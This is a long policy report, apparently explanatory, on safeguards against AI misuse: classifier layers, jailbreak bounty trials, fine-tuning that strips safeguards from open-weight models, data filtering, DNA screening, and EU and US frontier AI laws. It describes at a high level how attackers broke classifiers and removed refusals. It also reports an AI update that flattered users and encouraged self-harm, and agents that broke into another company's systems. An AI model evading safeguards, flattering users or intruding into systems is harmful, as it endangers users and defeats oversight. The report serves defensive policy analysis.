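Developers can verify some scientists and give them answers that classifiers would otherwise block. When it released ChatGPT agent, OpenAI was building a program to give vetted customers in fields such as biodefense detailed answers to dual-use questions, while still blocking help with weaponization. It planned to consider each applicant's biosafety, security and intended use. Anthropic exempts some organizations from certain classifiers after checking that they are legitimate, have basic security and have followed its rules in the past. It keeps monitoring them and can withdraw the exemption.

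Vetting lowers p, the probability that the asker intends harm, in the inequality for deciding when to answer. Anthropic's checks apply to organizations it already has a relationship with, so they work well for an established laboratory but do little for a doctor treating an overdose or a student at a university Anthropic has never dealt with. Every exempt account is also valuable to attackers, so applicants must show that they can protect their access. To judge such a program fairly, an outsider would need to know how many legitimate applicants it turns away, how long the others wait, and how often approved users abuse it.

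### When stronger safeguards switch on

Classifiers cost money and annoy customers, so companies reserve their strictest safeguards for models that reach capability thresholds, which the companies set themselves. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated frameworks that set such thresholds in 2025.

In May 2025, Anthropic applied its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) measures to Claude Opus 4 without having decided that the model had reached the threshold for them. Its policy called for the measures once a model could significantly help people with basic scientific training to obtain, produce or deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (Anthropic, 2025) explains that Opus 4 clearly outperformed its predecessor on tasks used as stand-ins for weapons work, and that some outside testers found it different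 in kind from any model they had tried. Anthropic could therefore no longer rule out that the model had reached the threshold. It also wanted to practice running the safeguards before it needed them, and it reserved the right to remove them if further tests were reassuring.

The live classifiers initially covered only biological weapons. Anthropic reports that it also introduced more than 100 security controls, mainly to stop outsiders from stealing the model's weights. The measures do not aim to withhold single, widely available facts, such as the formula of a nerve agent, so they largely do not cover a household poisoner who lacks one fact.

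OpenAI's corresponding level is "High" capability in biology and chemistry, meaning that a model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. As a precaution, OpenAI gave this rating to ChatGPT agent in July 2025, and it did the same for the reasoning version of GPT-5. It also prepared for experts who might use the model to modify known pathogens, which its threshold for novices did not require.

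According to AI Lab Watch's *ChatGPT Agent*, this was the first time that OpenAI's safeguards were "load-bearing". OpenAI could justify earlier releases by claiming that the model was not capable enough to be dangerous. From then on, the case for release depended on the safeguards, so an outsider checking that case had to examine them as well as the model.

**OpenAI, September 2026.** OpenAI withheld help with hacking from some users rather than from everyone. Its *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) describes GPT-5.4 Thinking, released in March, as the company's first general-purpose model with safeguards for High cyber capability. GPT-6 Astra, released on 3 September, was the first to reach the next level, "Critical". According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), this means that with the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways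 to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

According to Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*, the launch version handles defensive tasks such as reviewing code for weaknesses but blocks the creation of exploits. OpenAI planned to give the most advanced functions first to a group of testers and then to defenders through its Daybreak Blue program. OpenAI argues that such models should help defenders find flaws before attackers do. Far more people need to know how a computer attack works than how to enhance a pathogen, so a general refusal would hinder lawful users more in cybersecurity than in biology.

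### Why public disorder is harder to fence off

A developer can describe the dangerous part of chemistry fairly exactly. Anthropic, for example, says Claude should help with college chemistry homework but not with making Schedule 1 chemicals, which the Chemical Weapons Convention lists as substances with little use outside weapons. Biology has no single list as neat, but OpenAI's biologists could still define stages of weapon-making, label examples and compare their labels.

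No such list exists for disorder, because rioters and peaceful marchers need much the same facts. The rules for a disorder classifier could restrict urging people to burn a named building, but they would have to permit angry criticism of the people inside it. Most material that precedes a riot falls between these two. The rules would also have allowed the Southport rumor, which no classifier could have identified as false that night.

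The other controls are also poorly suited to preventing public disorder. OpenAI's fast classifier can set aside most conversations because they are plainly not about biology, but a filter for politics, crime and migration would flag many ordinary ones. Monitoring relies on an attacker returning over weeks, but someone can get an inflammatory post in one request. Verifying users before a model helps them write angry leaflets would probably amount to licensing political speech.

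Developers therefore depend mainly on refusal training for this subject, and it works best against open threats. On a hard set of long conversations, OpenAI's agent replied safely in 98.9% of cases involving extremism, 89.1% involving threatening hate and 80.3% involving threatening harassment. These scores cover messages that most people would recognize as wrong, so they are little evidence of how the model handles a heated but lawful leaflet, or a calm message that misidentifies a killer.

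### What the layers achieve together

OpenAI's figures allow a rough estimate of what layers add. Refusal training failed on 12.1% of the hardest prompts. The fast classifier catches 96.0% of biology conversations and the reasoning model 83.8% of the dangerous ones, so together they would catch about 80% (0.960 × 0.838). If each layer failed independently of the others, the share of hard requests that got a dangerous answer would be

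0.121 × (1 − 0.80) ≈ 0.024

or about one in 40. Someone who made 30 such requests would have roughly an even chance of getting at least one through. That person would also have set off the monitors again and again, and would still be far short of the dozens of good answers that a weapon is supposed to take. Persistence helps against a filter but makes an account easier to notice, so a company needs both kinds of control.

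The assumption that the layers fail independently is probably too generous. OpenAI measured the layers on different test sets, and a request that misleads one language model may well mislead another trained on similar examples. Cunningham and colleagues found that two separate classifiers agreed with each other more than with the probe. Pairing the probe with one classifier also stopped more attacks than pairing two classifiers, so a developer gains more from adding a different kind of layer than from adding another of the same kind.

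Trials with paid attackers are more realistic. Sharma and colleagues offered 405 people up to $15,000 to break a prototype. In an estimated 3,000 hours or more, none found a single method that got it to answer all ten forbidden questions even half as fully as an unprotected model. However, the prototype refused far too many harmless requests for a public product. In a later public challenge with an improved version, 339 people got past the classifiers on the first of eight questions about chemical weapons, but only four did so on all eight, after an average of about 50 hours each. Experts outside the reward program later broke the 2026 design with two classifiers in sequence, though they needed substantial effort and automated tools.

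Fifty hours of skilled work is a serious obstacle for a novice, but a much smaller one for an organized group. A novice could also use a method someone else discovered, so Anthropic pays up to $26,000 for reports of breaches and retrains its classifiers on them. In one test, retraining cut the success rate of later attacks from 11% to 0.53%. Building the new classifier took 30 to 40 minutes and testing it took one to two hours, though putting it into service can take days. Anthropic expected highly effective public methods of evasion to work on at most one day in every five to ten.

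This estimate is reassuring only if attackers need help for weeks. Anthropic acknowledges that someone might instead get a full plan quickly and carry it out without further help, but considers this less likely. It also points out that evasion methods tend to make the answers worse. Two methods that Cunningham and colleagues tried on Claude Opus 4 cut its accuracy on graduate-level science questions from 74% to 49% with one and 32% with the other. The gap between those results is a warning that a better method might reduce accuracy even less.

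### Who checks the companies' claims

A company that uses this approach writes the threshold, tests whether its model has crossed it, builds the safeguards and decides whether they are good enough. Anthropic's policy required safeguards robust to "persistent attempts to misuse" a model. The company took this to mean putting significant obstacles on the most likely routes to harm, and acknowledged that others might read the phrase more strictly. Anthropic's interpretation may be sensible, but nobody outside the company had the authority to reject it. At OpenAI, an internal body called the Safety Advisory Group found the safeguards sufficient, based on a report that the public can see only in summary.

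Companies also involve outsiders in testing. Cunningham and colleagues thank the UK's AI Security Institute, its American counterpart CAISI and the research organization FAR.AI for attacking versions of their system, although the breach figures come from Anthropic's own program. Krishna and colleagues report that Nemesys Insights and METR, a group that measures what AI systems can do, reviewed Amazon's test results and scoring. Nemesys had run the CBRN study itself. In each case the company chose the outsiders and published the account of their findings. The machine-learning conference ICLR accepted *Constitutional Classifiers++*, but peer reviewers judge a paper's reasoning and do not normally attack a company's live service.

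Developers have a good reason to keep details of their safeguards secret, since a full description would help people defeat them. Anthropic published a redacted version of its safeguards report and withheld details of the attacks it worries about. But this leaves readers unable to check whether the safeguards are as strong as described. According to *ChatGPT Agent*, a claim by OpenAI to have met its own standard for protecting the model against theft would be "basically unfalsifiable from the outside". The reason for secrecy applies only to publication, since a government institute with a duty of confidentiality could read the full reports without helping attackers.

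The thresholds depend on testing, which is becoming less reliable. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish a test from real use, so testers could miss a dangerous ability before release and the safeguards would never be triggered. Most company frameworks are still voluntary, though a few jurisdictions have begun to make some of these practices legal requirements.

Companies' figures are hard to compare, even when they are honest. Anthropic reports the share of all traffic that its classifiers refuse, while OpenAI reports recall and precision on its own test sets. Readers cannot tell from these figures which service is easier for a virologist to use or harder for an attacker to misuse. An outside body could find out by putting the same private set of dangerous and harmless questions to every service and publishing how often each one answers the dangerous questions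 and refuses the harmless ones.

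## What can be done about models that anyone can download?

Some controls still work after a model's weights are published. The developer can leave dangerous material out of the training data, test the most dangerous version that a user could make, and release the model in stages. Governments can control the DNA and chemicals that a weapon-maker would have to buy. The evidence is strongest for filtering the training data. Small models trained without certain biology texts still lacked that knowledge after long retraining, although they could use such a text when someone supplied it. Open models trail closed ones by roughly four to seven months, so a safeguard that exists only on hosted models delays access to a given ability by about that long.

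### What a download removes

Classifiers, monitors and account bans protect a hosted model because every request passes through the company's computers. Someone who downloads the weights runs the model on their own machine or a rented one. The developer can publish a classifier alongside the weights, but the user doesn't have to switch it on. Nobody else sees the user's requests or can notice if they return to the same subject for weeks, and there is no account to close.

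A downloaded model comes with its refusal training, but users can remove it with further training. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best defenses added after training lasted only around several hundred steps of adversarial fine-tuning (retraining meant to bring back what the developer suppressed) when independent testers attacked them. Some of these defenses were designed to resist such retraining. People have already retrained thousands of open text models to disable their safeguards, and modified open image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material.

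Nobody can undo the release of a downloadable model. When outsiders found that an April 2025 update of GPT-4o flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, OpenAI went back to the previous version. It couldn't do the same with its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, because existing copies would keep working even if the file were taken down. People download that model more than 3 million times a month from the model-sharing site Hugging Face.

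### How far behind are open models?

The research organization Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single capabilities index. In May 2026, it reported that the best open models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. The gap was 8 points on the index, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) compared the hacking skills of closed models with those of GLM-5.2, an open model that the Chinese company Z.ai had released in June. GLM-5.2 matched closed models four months older on short tasks and one almost seven months older on long simulated attacks. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) also tested mathematics, science and programming, and found the model as capable as GPT-5.2, which was six months older.

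| Measured by | Date | What the tests covered | Lag of the best open models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | General abilities | 3 months |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | General abilities | 4 months |
| CAISI | July 2026 | General abilities | 6 months |
| AISI | July 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI | October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |

These figures depend on the tests used. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2's coding between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, but CAISI found it well below the older Opus 4.6 on its own private programming test. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, concludes from a similar comparison that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two. Interconnects, a newsletter about AI models, objects that tests by Epoch and CAISI may instead overstate the gap, because they test coding with a bare-bones setup rather than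 the tools the models trained with. AISI also thinks it slightly underestimated the open models, and warns that its result does not predict whether they will match the large jump in hacking ability that closed models made in April 2026.

People can't run every published model at home. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on data-center chips, which most people would have to rent. But Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough for a consumer graphics card perform as well as the best models from a year earlier or less.

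### What the lag means for hosted safeguards

If a developer perfectly blocks access to a dangerous ability in its closed model, the block delays a determined person until an open model has the same ability. Comparing GPT-5 with Kimi K2.6 gives a rough estimate of that delay. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 with extra biological safeguards, and the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K2.6 with open weights in April 2026. They score 150.0 and 151.6 on Epoch's index, with overlapping margins of error. The index measures general ability rather than skill in biology, but if the two models are about equally useful there, GPT-5's safeguards held back its level of help for about eight months.

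Safeguards on hosted models are still worth having because they withhold whatever the newest closed models can do beyond the best open one, and they stop people who lack the skill or patience to run a model themselves. They also give defenders time, though how much a few months helps varies by field. A government that has already drafted rules on ordering DNA could bring them in within that time, but a new vaccine would usually take longer. In computer security, a published fix can help attackers. Epoch reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3, a later Z.ai model, built working attacks on six Firefox releases, at roughly $1,000 each, from security fixes that were public but had not yet reached users.

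### Leaving dangerous material out of the training data

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, asked whether filtering training data could prevent a model from learning about dual-use biology. They trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on 550 billion tokens of text. They trained one on the full text and the others on a version from which software had removed texts on that subject.

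The filter worked in two stages. A program looked for terms common in papers on dangerous biology and passed any document with fewer than two of them, which cleared more than 90% of the collection with very little computing. A small classifier, trained on about 198,000 labeled documents, then checked the rest. This took less than 1% of the computing needed to train the model. The strictest version skipped the classifier and discarded everything the word search caught, about 8% of the main collection, including plenty of harmless science.

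The researchers tested the models' knowledge with a public set of multiple-choice questions that serve as a harmless stand-in for weapons knowledge. Always picking the longest answer scored 46%, when guessing should score 25%. They therefore dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and wrote a second version in which the model never saw the options side by side. The filtered models did no better than chance on the second version, and their scores on unrelated subjects did not fall.

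The researchers then tried to put the knowledge back by retraining the models on 305 million tokens of biology papers over 10,000 steps. The filtered models resisted this retraining more than ten times longer than models whose developers had suppressed the knowledge after training. Retraining on ordinary Wikipedia text undid that suppression but had no effect on the filtered models. A model can apparently recover knowledge it once learned far more easily than it can learn it for the first time.

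Filtering has a clear limit, because a filtered model still answered questions about a relevant passage well when the researchers gave it one. Adding a second defense that scrambles the model's processing of hazardous topics prevented this. But when the researchers both supplied passages and retrained the model, they defeated every defense they tried. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person who can find the passage could also read it without a model. That is true for a single fact, but a novice may need the model to explain a paper they found and could not follow.

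The low cost of the attack is also a reason for caution. The retraining took 17 hours on two high-end chips, or about $100 at a hypothetical rental price of $3 per chip-hour. Filtering survived that attack, but the experiment doesn't show whether it would survive one by an organized group with more resources. Casper and colleagues say it is unclear whether the need to collect suitable training text would stop an attacker who can afford the computing.

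Later work suggests that developers can make it harder to restore dangerous knowledge to a model. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, interrupted ordinary training on a filtered collection with steps that pushed the model away from predicting medical text, which stood in for dangerous material. At 1 billion parameters, an attacker needed more than 20 times as much medical text to bring this model up to the level of an unfiltered one as to do the same for a model that had only been filtered. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) cites evidence from Rathi and Radford that filtering removes more of the targeted ability from larger models, though the models Rathi and Radford tested had at most 1.8 billion parameters. Both results come from models far smaller than the ones people use, and Casper and colleagues mention an attempt to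 filter gpt-oss that did not work.

Filtering training data is a weaker safeguard for models trained on genetic sequences than for those trained on text. The developers of Evo 2, a model that predicts and writes DNA, left out the genomes of viruses that infect humans. Chan and colleagues describe how other researchers retrained it on data from 110 such viruses and gave it a modest ability to recognize variants of the COVID-19 virus that evade immunity. They also cite a survey of biological AI tools in which 61.5% of those rated potentially dangerous were fully open-source, which means that people who want such tools often have no filter to get around.

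In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026), Rathi and Radford accept that filtering training data is poorly suited to dual-use information, but still consider it safer than the alternatives. They argue that a developer could train a separate version on the removed material fairly cheaply, while doing so would be expensive for an outsider. A company could then publish the filtered model and host the other version for vetted laboratories.

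A political objection to filtering training data is that a method for keeping a model from learning about pathogens could also keep it from learning about a massacre. *Position* (2026), an essay subtitled *The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit*, adds that whoever filters a public data collection also shapes other models trained on it, without their developers' knowledge. Publishing the filter's rules would let outsiders check for this, but a list of what to exclude is also a rough guide to what is dangerous. Filtering offers almost no protection against public disorder. Casper and colleagues report that it does not durably remove simple tendencies such as toxic language, and the ability to write persuasively is enough to produce inflammatory text.

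### Testing and staged release

A company can test a hosted model as the public will use it, but the developer of an open model needs to test the worst version that a capable user could make. To do that, the developer has to remove the model's refusals and retrain it on dangerous material. Casper and colleagues knew of only one leading open model, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported doing this before release. The developers of the weaker Apertus models did part of it by testing versions without refusals.

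CAISI tested the safeguards of GLM-5.2 after its release. The model answered sensitive biology questions more often and in more detail than the American models in the comparison, though less often than other Chinese models. CAISI graded whether the model complied, not whether its answers were correct. CAISI treats the results as a minimum because anyone running the model privately can remove the refusals. Defenders can use such a test to learn what is already in circulation, but it comes too late to affect the decision to publish.

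Tests before release have to account for better retraining methods that may be discovered later. If someone finds one, a company can fix a model it hosts, but the publisher of an open model can't fix copies people have already downloaded. The publisher therefore needs a wider margin between what the model can do in tests and what would be dangerous.

Staged release postpones the decision whether to publish a model's weights. The developer first offers the model through its own service or to a limited group, watches for unexpected uses, and publishes the weights if it finds nothing alarming. This is better at revealing what a model can do than at catching people who mean harm, because they can wait for the weights. Casper and colleagues also discuss keeping some of a model's layers on the developer's server, but this slows the model down, and attackers may be able to reconstruct the missing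 layers. Encrypting the whole model so that it runs only on approved inputs works today for models with tens of millions of parameters, about a hundredth the size of the small models in the filtering experiments.

### Should developers publish weights at all?

Open models have practical advantages. A hospital can run one without sending patients' data to another company, adapt it to its own records, and be sure that nobody will change it without warning. Open models can also be much cheaper. One long simulated attack in AISI's tests cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with the open model GLM-5.2, and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, which is also open. Competition from open models limits what a few large companies can charge and decide.

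Openness also makes it easier for outsiders to check companies' claims. CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2 and tested it on its own servers, without needing anything from Z.ai. To measure the full abilities of the American models, CAISI used versions with their outer safeguards switched off, which the public cannot get. Casper and colleagues credit the release of DeepSeek's R1 with enabling independent safety research on a model close to the frontier.

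The case for limits is that these benefits do not require publishing every ability, and that a mistaken release cannot be undone. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems in July 2026. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can fend off millions more. Papadatos, of the nonprofit SaferAI, calls this overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics within a week and a hospital cannot adapt that quickly.

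Delangue's argument is serious for hacking but weaker for pathogens, because a developer can filter out material on enhancing viruses and keep most of the benefits of openness. Small gains from successive releases also add up, which weakens the defense that a particular release changes nothing because a comparable model is already available.

### Open models in the law, and developers abroad

The EU's AI Act places fewer duties on providers of open models but does not exempt them altogether. Every provider of a general-purpose model must have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. Providers must also prepare technical documentation for the authorities and for companies that build on the model, unless they publish the model's weights and architecture and license it so that anyone can use, modify and distribute it. This exemption does not cover models that pose "systemic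 risk", which the Act presumes of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Providers of those models must meet the same requirements for risk assessment and safeguards whether the model is open or closed.

That threshold may miss the models that matter here. Epoch estimates that Moonshot trained its January 2026 model, Kimi K2.5, with 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations, and gives similar figures for open models from Z.ai, DeepSeek and Alibaba, all below the threshold. GPT-5 used an estimated 6.6 × 10²⁵ operations, about 11 times as many as Kimi K2.5, but scores less than two points higher on the index. Epoch calls the GPT-5 figure speculative, and the European Commission can also designate a model below the threshold. Still, Gupta and Reddie (2026) have a point when they argue in *The LLM Mirage* that regulators chose computing power because they could count it, and that it is a poor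 measure of what a model could help someone do.

These duties mostly don't apply to people who alter an open model. Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, someone who retrains a model becomes its provider only if the retraining uses more than about a third of the original computing. The attack in the filtering experiments retrained the model on 305 million tokens, about 0.06% of the 550 billion used in the original training. Someone who strips a model's safeguards with so little retraining therefore has no duties as a provider, although the criminal law on weapons still applies to them.

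American rules cover open models even less. A January 2025 export rule covered the weights of the most advanced closed models but exempted published ones, and the Commerce Department announced within four months that it would rescind the rule. The White House's voluntary framework for reviewing the cyber risks of frontier models does not cover open models either, according to The Next Web.

A country that wanted stricter rules would still struggle to apply them to foreign developers. The AI Act covers anyone who places a model on the EU market, wherever they are based. This gives the Commission leverage over companies with European customers, but very little over a laboratory that uploads a model and sells nothing there. Limiting the supply of chips has not stopped foreign firms from building strong models. Gupta and Reddie note that Chinese firms trained Hunyuan-Large and DeepSeek-R1 on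 chips that complied with American export controls. If American developers filtered their open models and a Chinese competitor did not, a would-be attacker would download the unfiltered one.

Governments can regulate businesses on their own territory that host, rent out or build on foreign models. This would make an unfiltered model harder to find, but would not remove copies already on private computers. Security Council Resolution 1540 could be a basis for agreeing on common filtering. However, it is unclear whether publishing weights counts as the kind of help the resolution requires states to outlaw, just as it is unclear whether a chatbot's answer does.

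### Controlling DNA and chemicals

Physical controls work the same way whichever model a person used and wherever its developer is based. For biology, the main checkpoint is DNA synthesis, which Chan and colleagues describe as the step at which a digital sequence, however it was designed, becomes a molecule that can multiply in a living system. Most laboratories order synthetic DNA from specialist companies. Companies that screen orders compare each one with the sequences of known pathogens and toxins, and check that the customer is a real institution with a plausible need. An employee then reviews the matches, many of which are false alarms because dangerous organisms share genes with harmless relatives.

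Screening of DNA orders has gaps. A company cannot see what a customer ordered from its competitors, and benchtop machines let laboratories make DNA without placing an order. AI design software can also propose a protein that works like a known toxin but has a quite different sequence, which a search for similar sequences may miss. Chan and colleagues cite a test in which language-model agents evaded screening better than the median human expert. Screeners can respond by predicting what a sequence does, as well as checking what it resembles, and by giving more weight to who is ordering.

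At the start of 2026, neither the United States nor the EU had a general law requiring suppliers to screen, though both were moving in that direction. Many large suppliers screen voluntarily through an industry consortium founded in 2009. A 2024 White House framework would have required federally funded researchers to buy only from suppliers that screen. In May 2025 an executive order gave officials 90 days to revise or replace it, and they missed the deadline. The Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act, a bipartisan Senate bill of 2026, would make screening compulsory whoever pays for the research. The European Commission's proposed Biotech Act of December 2025 would place similar duties on suppliers if the European Parliament and the member states agree to it.

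Rules on chemicals are older and firmer. Countries require export licenses for many of the chemicals on the Chemical Weapons Convention's lists. To help prevent homemade bombs, an EU regulation in force since 2021 restricts the sale to private individuals of certain ingredients for explosives above set concentrations. It also requires shops and online marketplaces to report suspicious purchases within 24 hours. The United States licenses buyers of finished explosives, but its main program for securing dangerous chemicals at industrial sites lapsed in July 2023, when Congress did not renew it.

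The seller of a restricted acid has an advantage over any chatbot, open or closed, because the seller can ask why a customer wants it, check identification and refuse the sale. But shops can't reasonably restrict household products, so there are few other safeguards against poisonings and small attacks that use them once someone has the model on their own computer.

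## What do laws on the most capable AI models require?

Laws on the most capable AI models mostly require developers to plan for catastrophic misuse, publish the plan, follow it and report serious accidents. The European Union also requires developers to test their models and can order a model off the market. California's law has applied since January 2026, and similar laws in New York and Illinois take effect in January 2027. None of the three state laws lets an official block a release because the model is dangerous, and by early December 2026 Congress had not passed a law that would. The state laws cover only very large-scale harm, so they do not apply to most of the ways a chatbot's answer could contribute to violence.

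### The European Union

The AI Act's strictest duties for general-purpose models apply to those that pose "systemic risk", meaning a risk that comes with the most advanced abilities and could spread widely enough to affect public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. A model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations is presumed to pose such a risk, and its developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks, though it may argue that the model does not. Article 55 requires developers of models with systemic risk to evaluate them, including by attacking them as a misuser would, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft.

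A Code of Practice, published in July 2025, spells out how to do this. Companies can sign it to show that they comply with the Act. Signatories must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, loss of human control, and harmful manipulation. For weapons, they assess whether the model significantly lowers the barriers for people who want to design, obtain or use them, or significantly increases the damage such people could do. Before release, a signatory reports its findings to the Commission's AI Office and normally has to bring in independent evaluators. The company sets its own levels of acceptable risk and may release a model only if it judges the model to be within them.

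OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the Code in 2025, and xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta declined, so it must show its compliance with the Act another way. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also ask developers to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and fine those that refuse. Developers have until August 2027 to bring models already on the market in August 2025 into compliance.

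### Three states, one template

California's legislature passed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024, but the governor vetoed it (Goodwin, *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk*, 2025). Its successor, SB 53, became the model for the laws in New York and Illinois. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after negotiating changes, which the legislature passed in March 2026 (Pozza, Scott and White). Illinois followed on 6 July 2026 and was the first state to require independent audits (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026).

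The full texts show how closely the states copied one another. They are AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which is the version before the signed copy.

| | EU AI Act and Code | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
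| Models covered | Presumed above 10²⁵ operations | Above 10²⁶ operations | Same as California | Same as California |
| Who has the full duties | Every developer of such a model | Developers with annual revenue above $500 million | Same | Same |
| Harms named | CBRN weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, harmful manipulation | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage, through listed causes | Same | Same |
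| Outside checks | Independent evaluators, with exceptions | Company discloses how far it used them | Same as California | Yearly independent audit from 2028 |
| Reporting incidents | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Highest fine | 3% of turnover or €15 million | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | Same as New York |

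All three states shorten the reporting deadline to 24 hours when an incident threatens imminent death or serious injury. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that the three laws together amount to a national standard, because developers offer the same models across the country.

A frontier developer with less than $500 million in revenue has lighter duties. It must publish a basic report with each new model, including details such as the model's intended uses and restrictions, and it must report critical safety incidents. The civil penalties in all three laws apply only to large developers, so smaller ones cannot be fined under them for failing to comply.

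### What counts as help with a weapon

The state laws define a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to harm on the scale in the table. The model must do so in one of three ways: by providing "expert-level assistance" in creating or releasing a CBRN weapon; by carrying out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it; or by escaping the control of its developer or user. A chatbot that only gives information can normally contribute only in the first way.

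SB 53 excludes much of this help. A risk does not count if it comes from information that the public could already find "in a substantially similar form" from a source other than a foundation model, the legal term for a broadly trained general-purpose model. New York and Illinois copied the exclusion. The California legislature added it to SB 53 during debate, along with an exemption for lawful federal activity, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis.

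Suppose a user with some training in chemistry asks a chatbot how a state once produced a nerve agent, and receives a two-page answer that draws on five published papers and a declassified report. Every fact in the answer is public, so the company's lawyer could argue that the exclusion applies. A prosecutor could reply that the form of the answer is new, because no public source puts those facts together in that order, in plain language, for a reader at that level.

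The prosecutor's reading fits the words better. If it were enough for each fact to be public somewhere, the legislature would not have needed to mention form. But SB 53 defines neither "publicly accessible" nor "substantially similar", so it is also unclear whether a paywalled paper or a report that exists in only one archive counts as publicly accessible.

A user might try a step, fail, describe what happened and ask what went wrong. The exclusion hardly fits the model's diagnosis, because it concerns that particular attempt and has never appeared anywhere. This kind of help also seems the most likely to matter, because a textbook cannot give it. The answer would still have to be expert-level and create a foreseeable risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or of the equivalent damage.

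The wording also leaves existing AI out of the baseline, whereas Meta's safety framework includes it. Under SB 53, a developer cannot excuse its model by showing that a competitor's chatbot gives similar answers. It could perhaps point to a website where somebody had posted a chatbot's answers, and each such post would then widen the exclusion.

Uplift trials and the exclusion both compare a model with public sources, but they can give opposite results because a trial measures what people manage to do, while the exclusion depends on whether the information exists. If novices cannot find or follow a public paper within six hours and a model explains it to them, the trial will show a large gain, but the company's lawyer can still call the information public. The EU's Code avoids this problem because its only test is whether the model "significantly" lowers the barriers, though the company has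 to judge what that word means.

The exclusion determines whether a developer has to treat the risk as catastrophic when it writes its safety plan and reports on a new model. It does not affect which answers are legal, because none of the state laws forbids a model to give any particular answer. A company that reads the exclusion broadly can leave compiled answers out of its assessment, and few outsiders would be able to notice.

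### Enforcing a company's own promises

A large developer in California must publish a "frontier AI framework" that describes how it sets danger thresholds, tests for them, applies safeguards, uses outside assessors, protects its model weights and responds to incidents. It must also explain how it manages catastrophic risks from models it uses only internally, and send the state a summary of its assessments of those risks, by default every three months. The law does not prescribe particular tests or minimum safeguards, but it requires the developer to follow its own framework. It also prohibits materially false statements about compliance, and the attorney general can sue over them.

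This makes voluntary promises enforceable but lets the company decide what to promise. The company may weaken its framework if it publishes the new version within 30 days and gives a reason. Fines for broken promises also give lawyers a reason to prefer vague ones. To limit vagueness, New York's version requires the company to describe "in detail" how it handles each subject. It also lets an office in the state's financial regulator add reporting requirements.

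The Illinois audit has the same limit, since a developer that faithfully followed a weak framework would pass. The auditor must have no financial interest in the company, its pay cannot depend on its findings, and it may read documents without the usual redactions. It reports whether the developer has substantially complied with the law and assesses the developer's internal controls. New York legislators also considered audits, but the final RAISE Act left them out, along with whistleblower protections and higher fines, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

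The law firm Akerman calls the Illinois law "intentionally modest" and considers this its strength, because the law covers dangers that hardly anyone would leave unregulated and mainly requires disclosure. A practical argument for this restraint is that testing methods change within months, no state agency knows them as well as the companies do, and published frameworks let researchers compare companies. California also protects employees who report a substantial danger, and their reports may reveal more than any document the company writes about itself.

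The fines are small for companies this large. A firm with $20 billion in worldwide turnover risks up to $600 million under the EU's 3% rule and up to $1 million for a single violation in California. A public finding that a company had lied about its safeguards would probably cost it more than that in lost customers.

SB 53 requires developers to report "critical safety incidents", but these mostly don't include a model giving dangerous help. The law lists four kinds of incident: theft of or tampering with model weights that leads to death or injury, harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about, loss of control that causes death or injury, and a model deceiving its developer in a way that raises catastrophic risk. Suppose that a software error switches off a company's classifiers for a week, and a user gets detailed guidance on a pathogen before an employee notices. If nobody is hurt,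 the lapse fits none of the four, so the company need not tell the state unless it has promised to in its own framework.

Aviation regulators learn a great deal from near misses, and a law on AI could let its regulators do the same. But requiring a report of every successful evasion of a safeguard would overwhelm a small office with trivial cases. A law could instead require reports only when a model that has crossed its developer's own danger threshold gives help that its safeguards should have blocked.

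### The federal proposals

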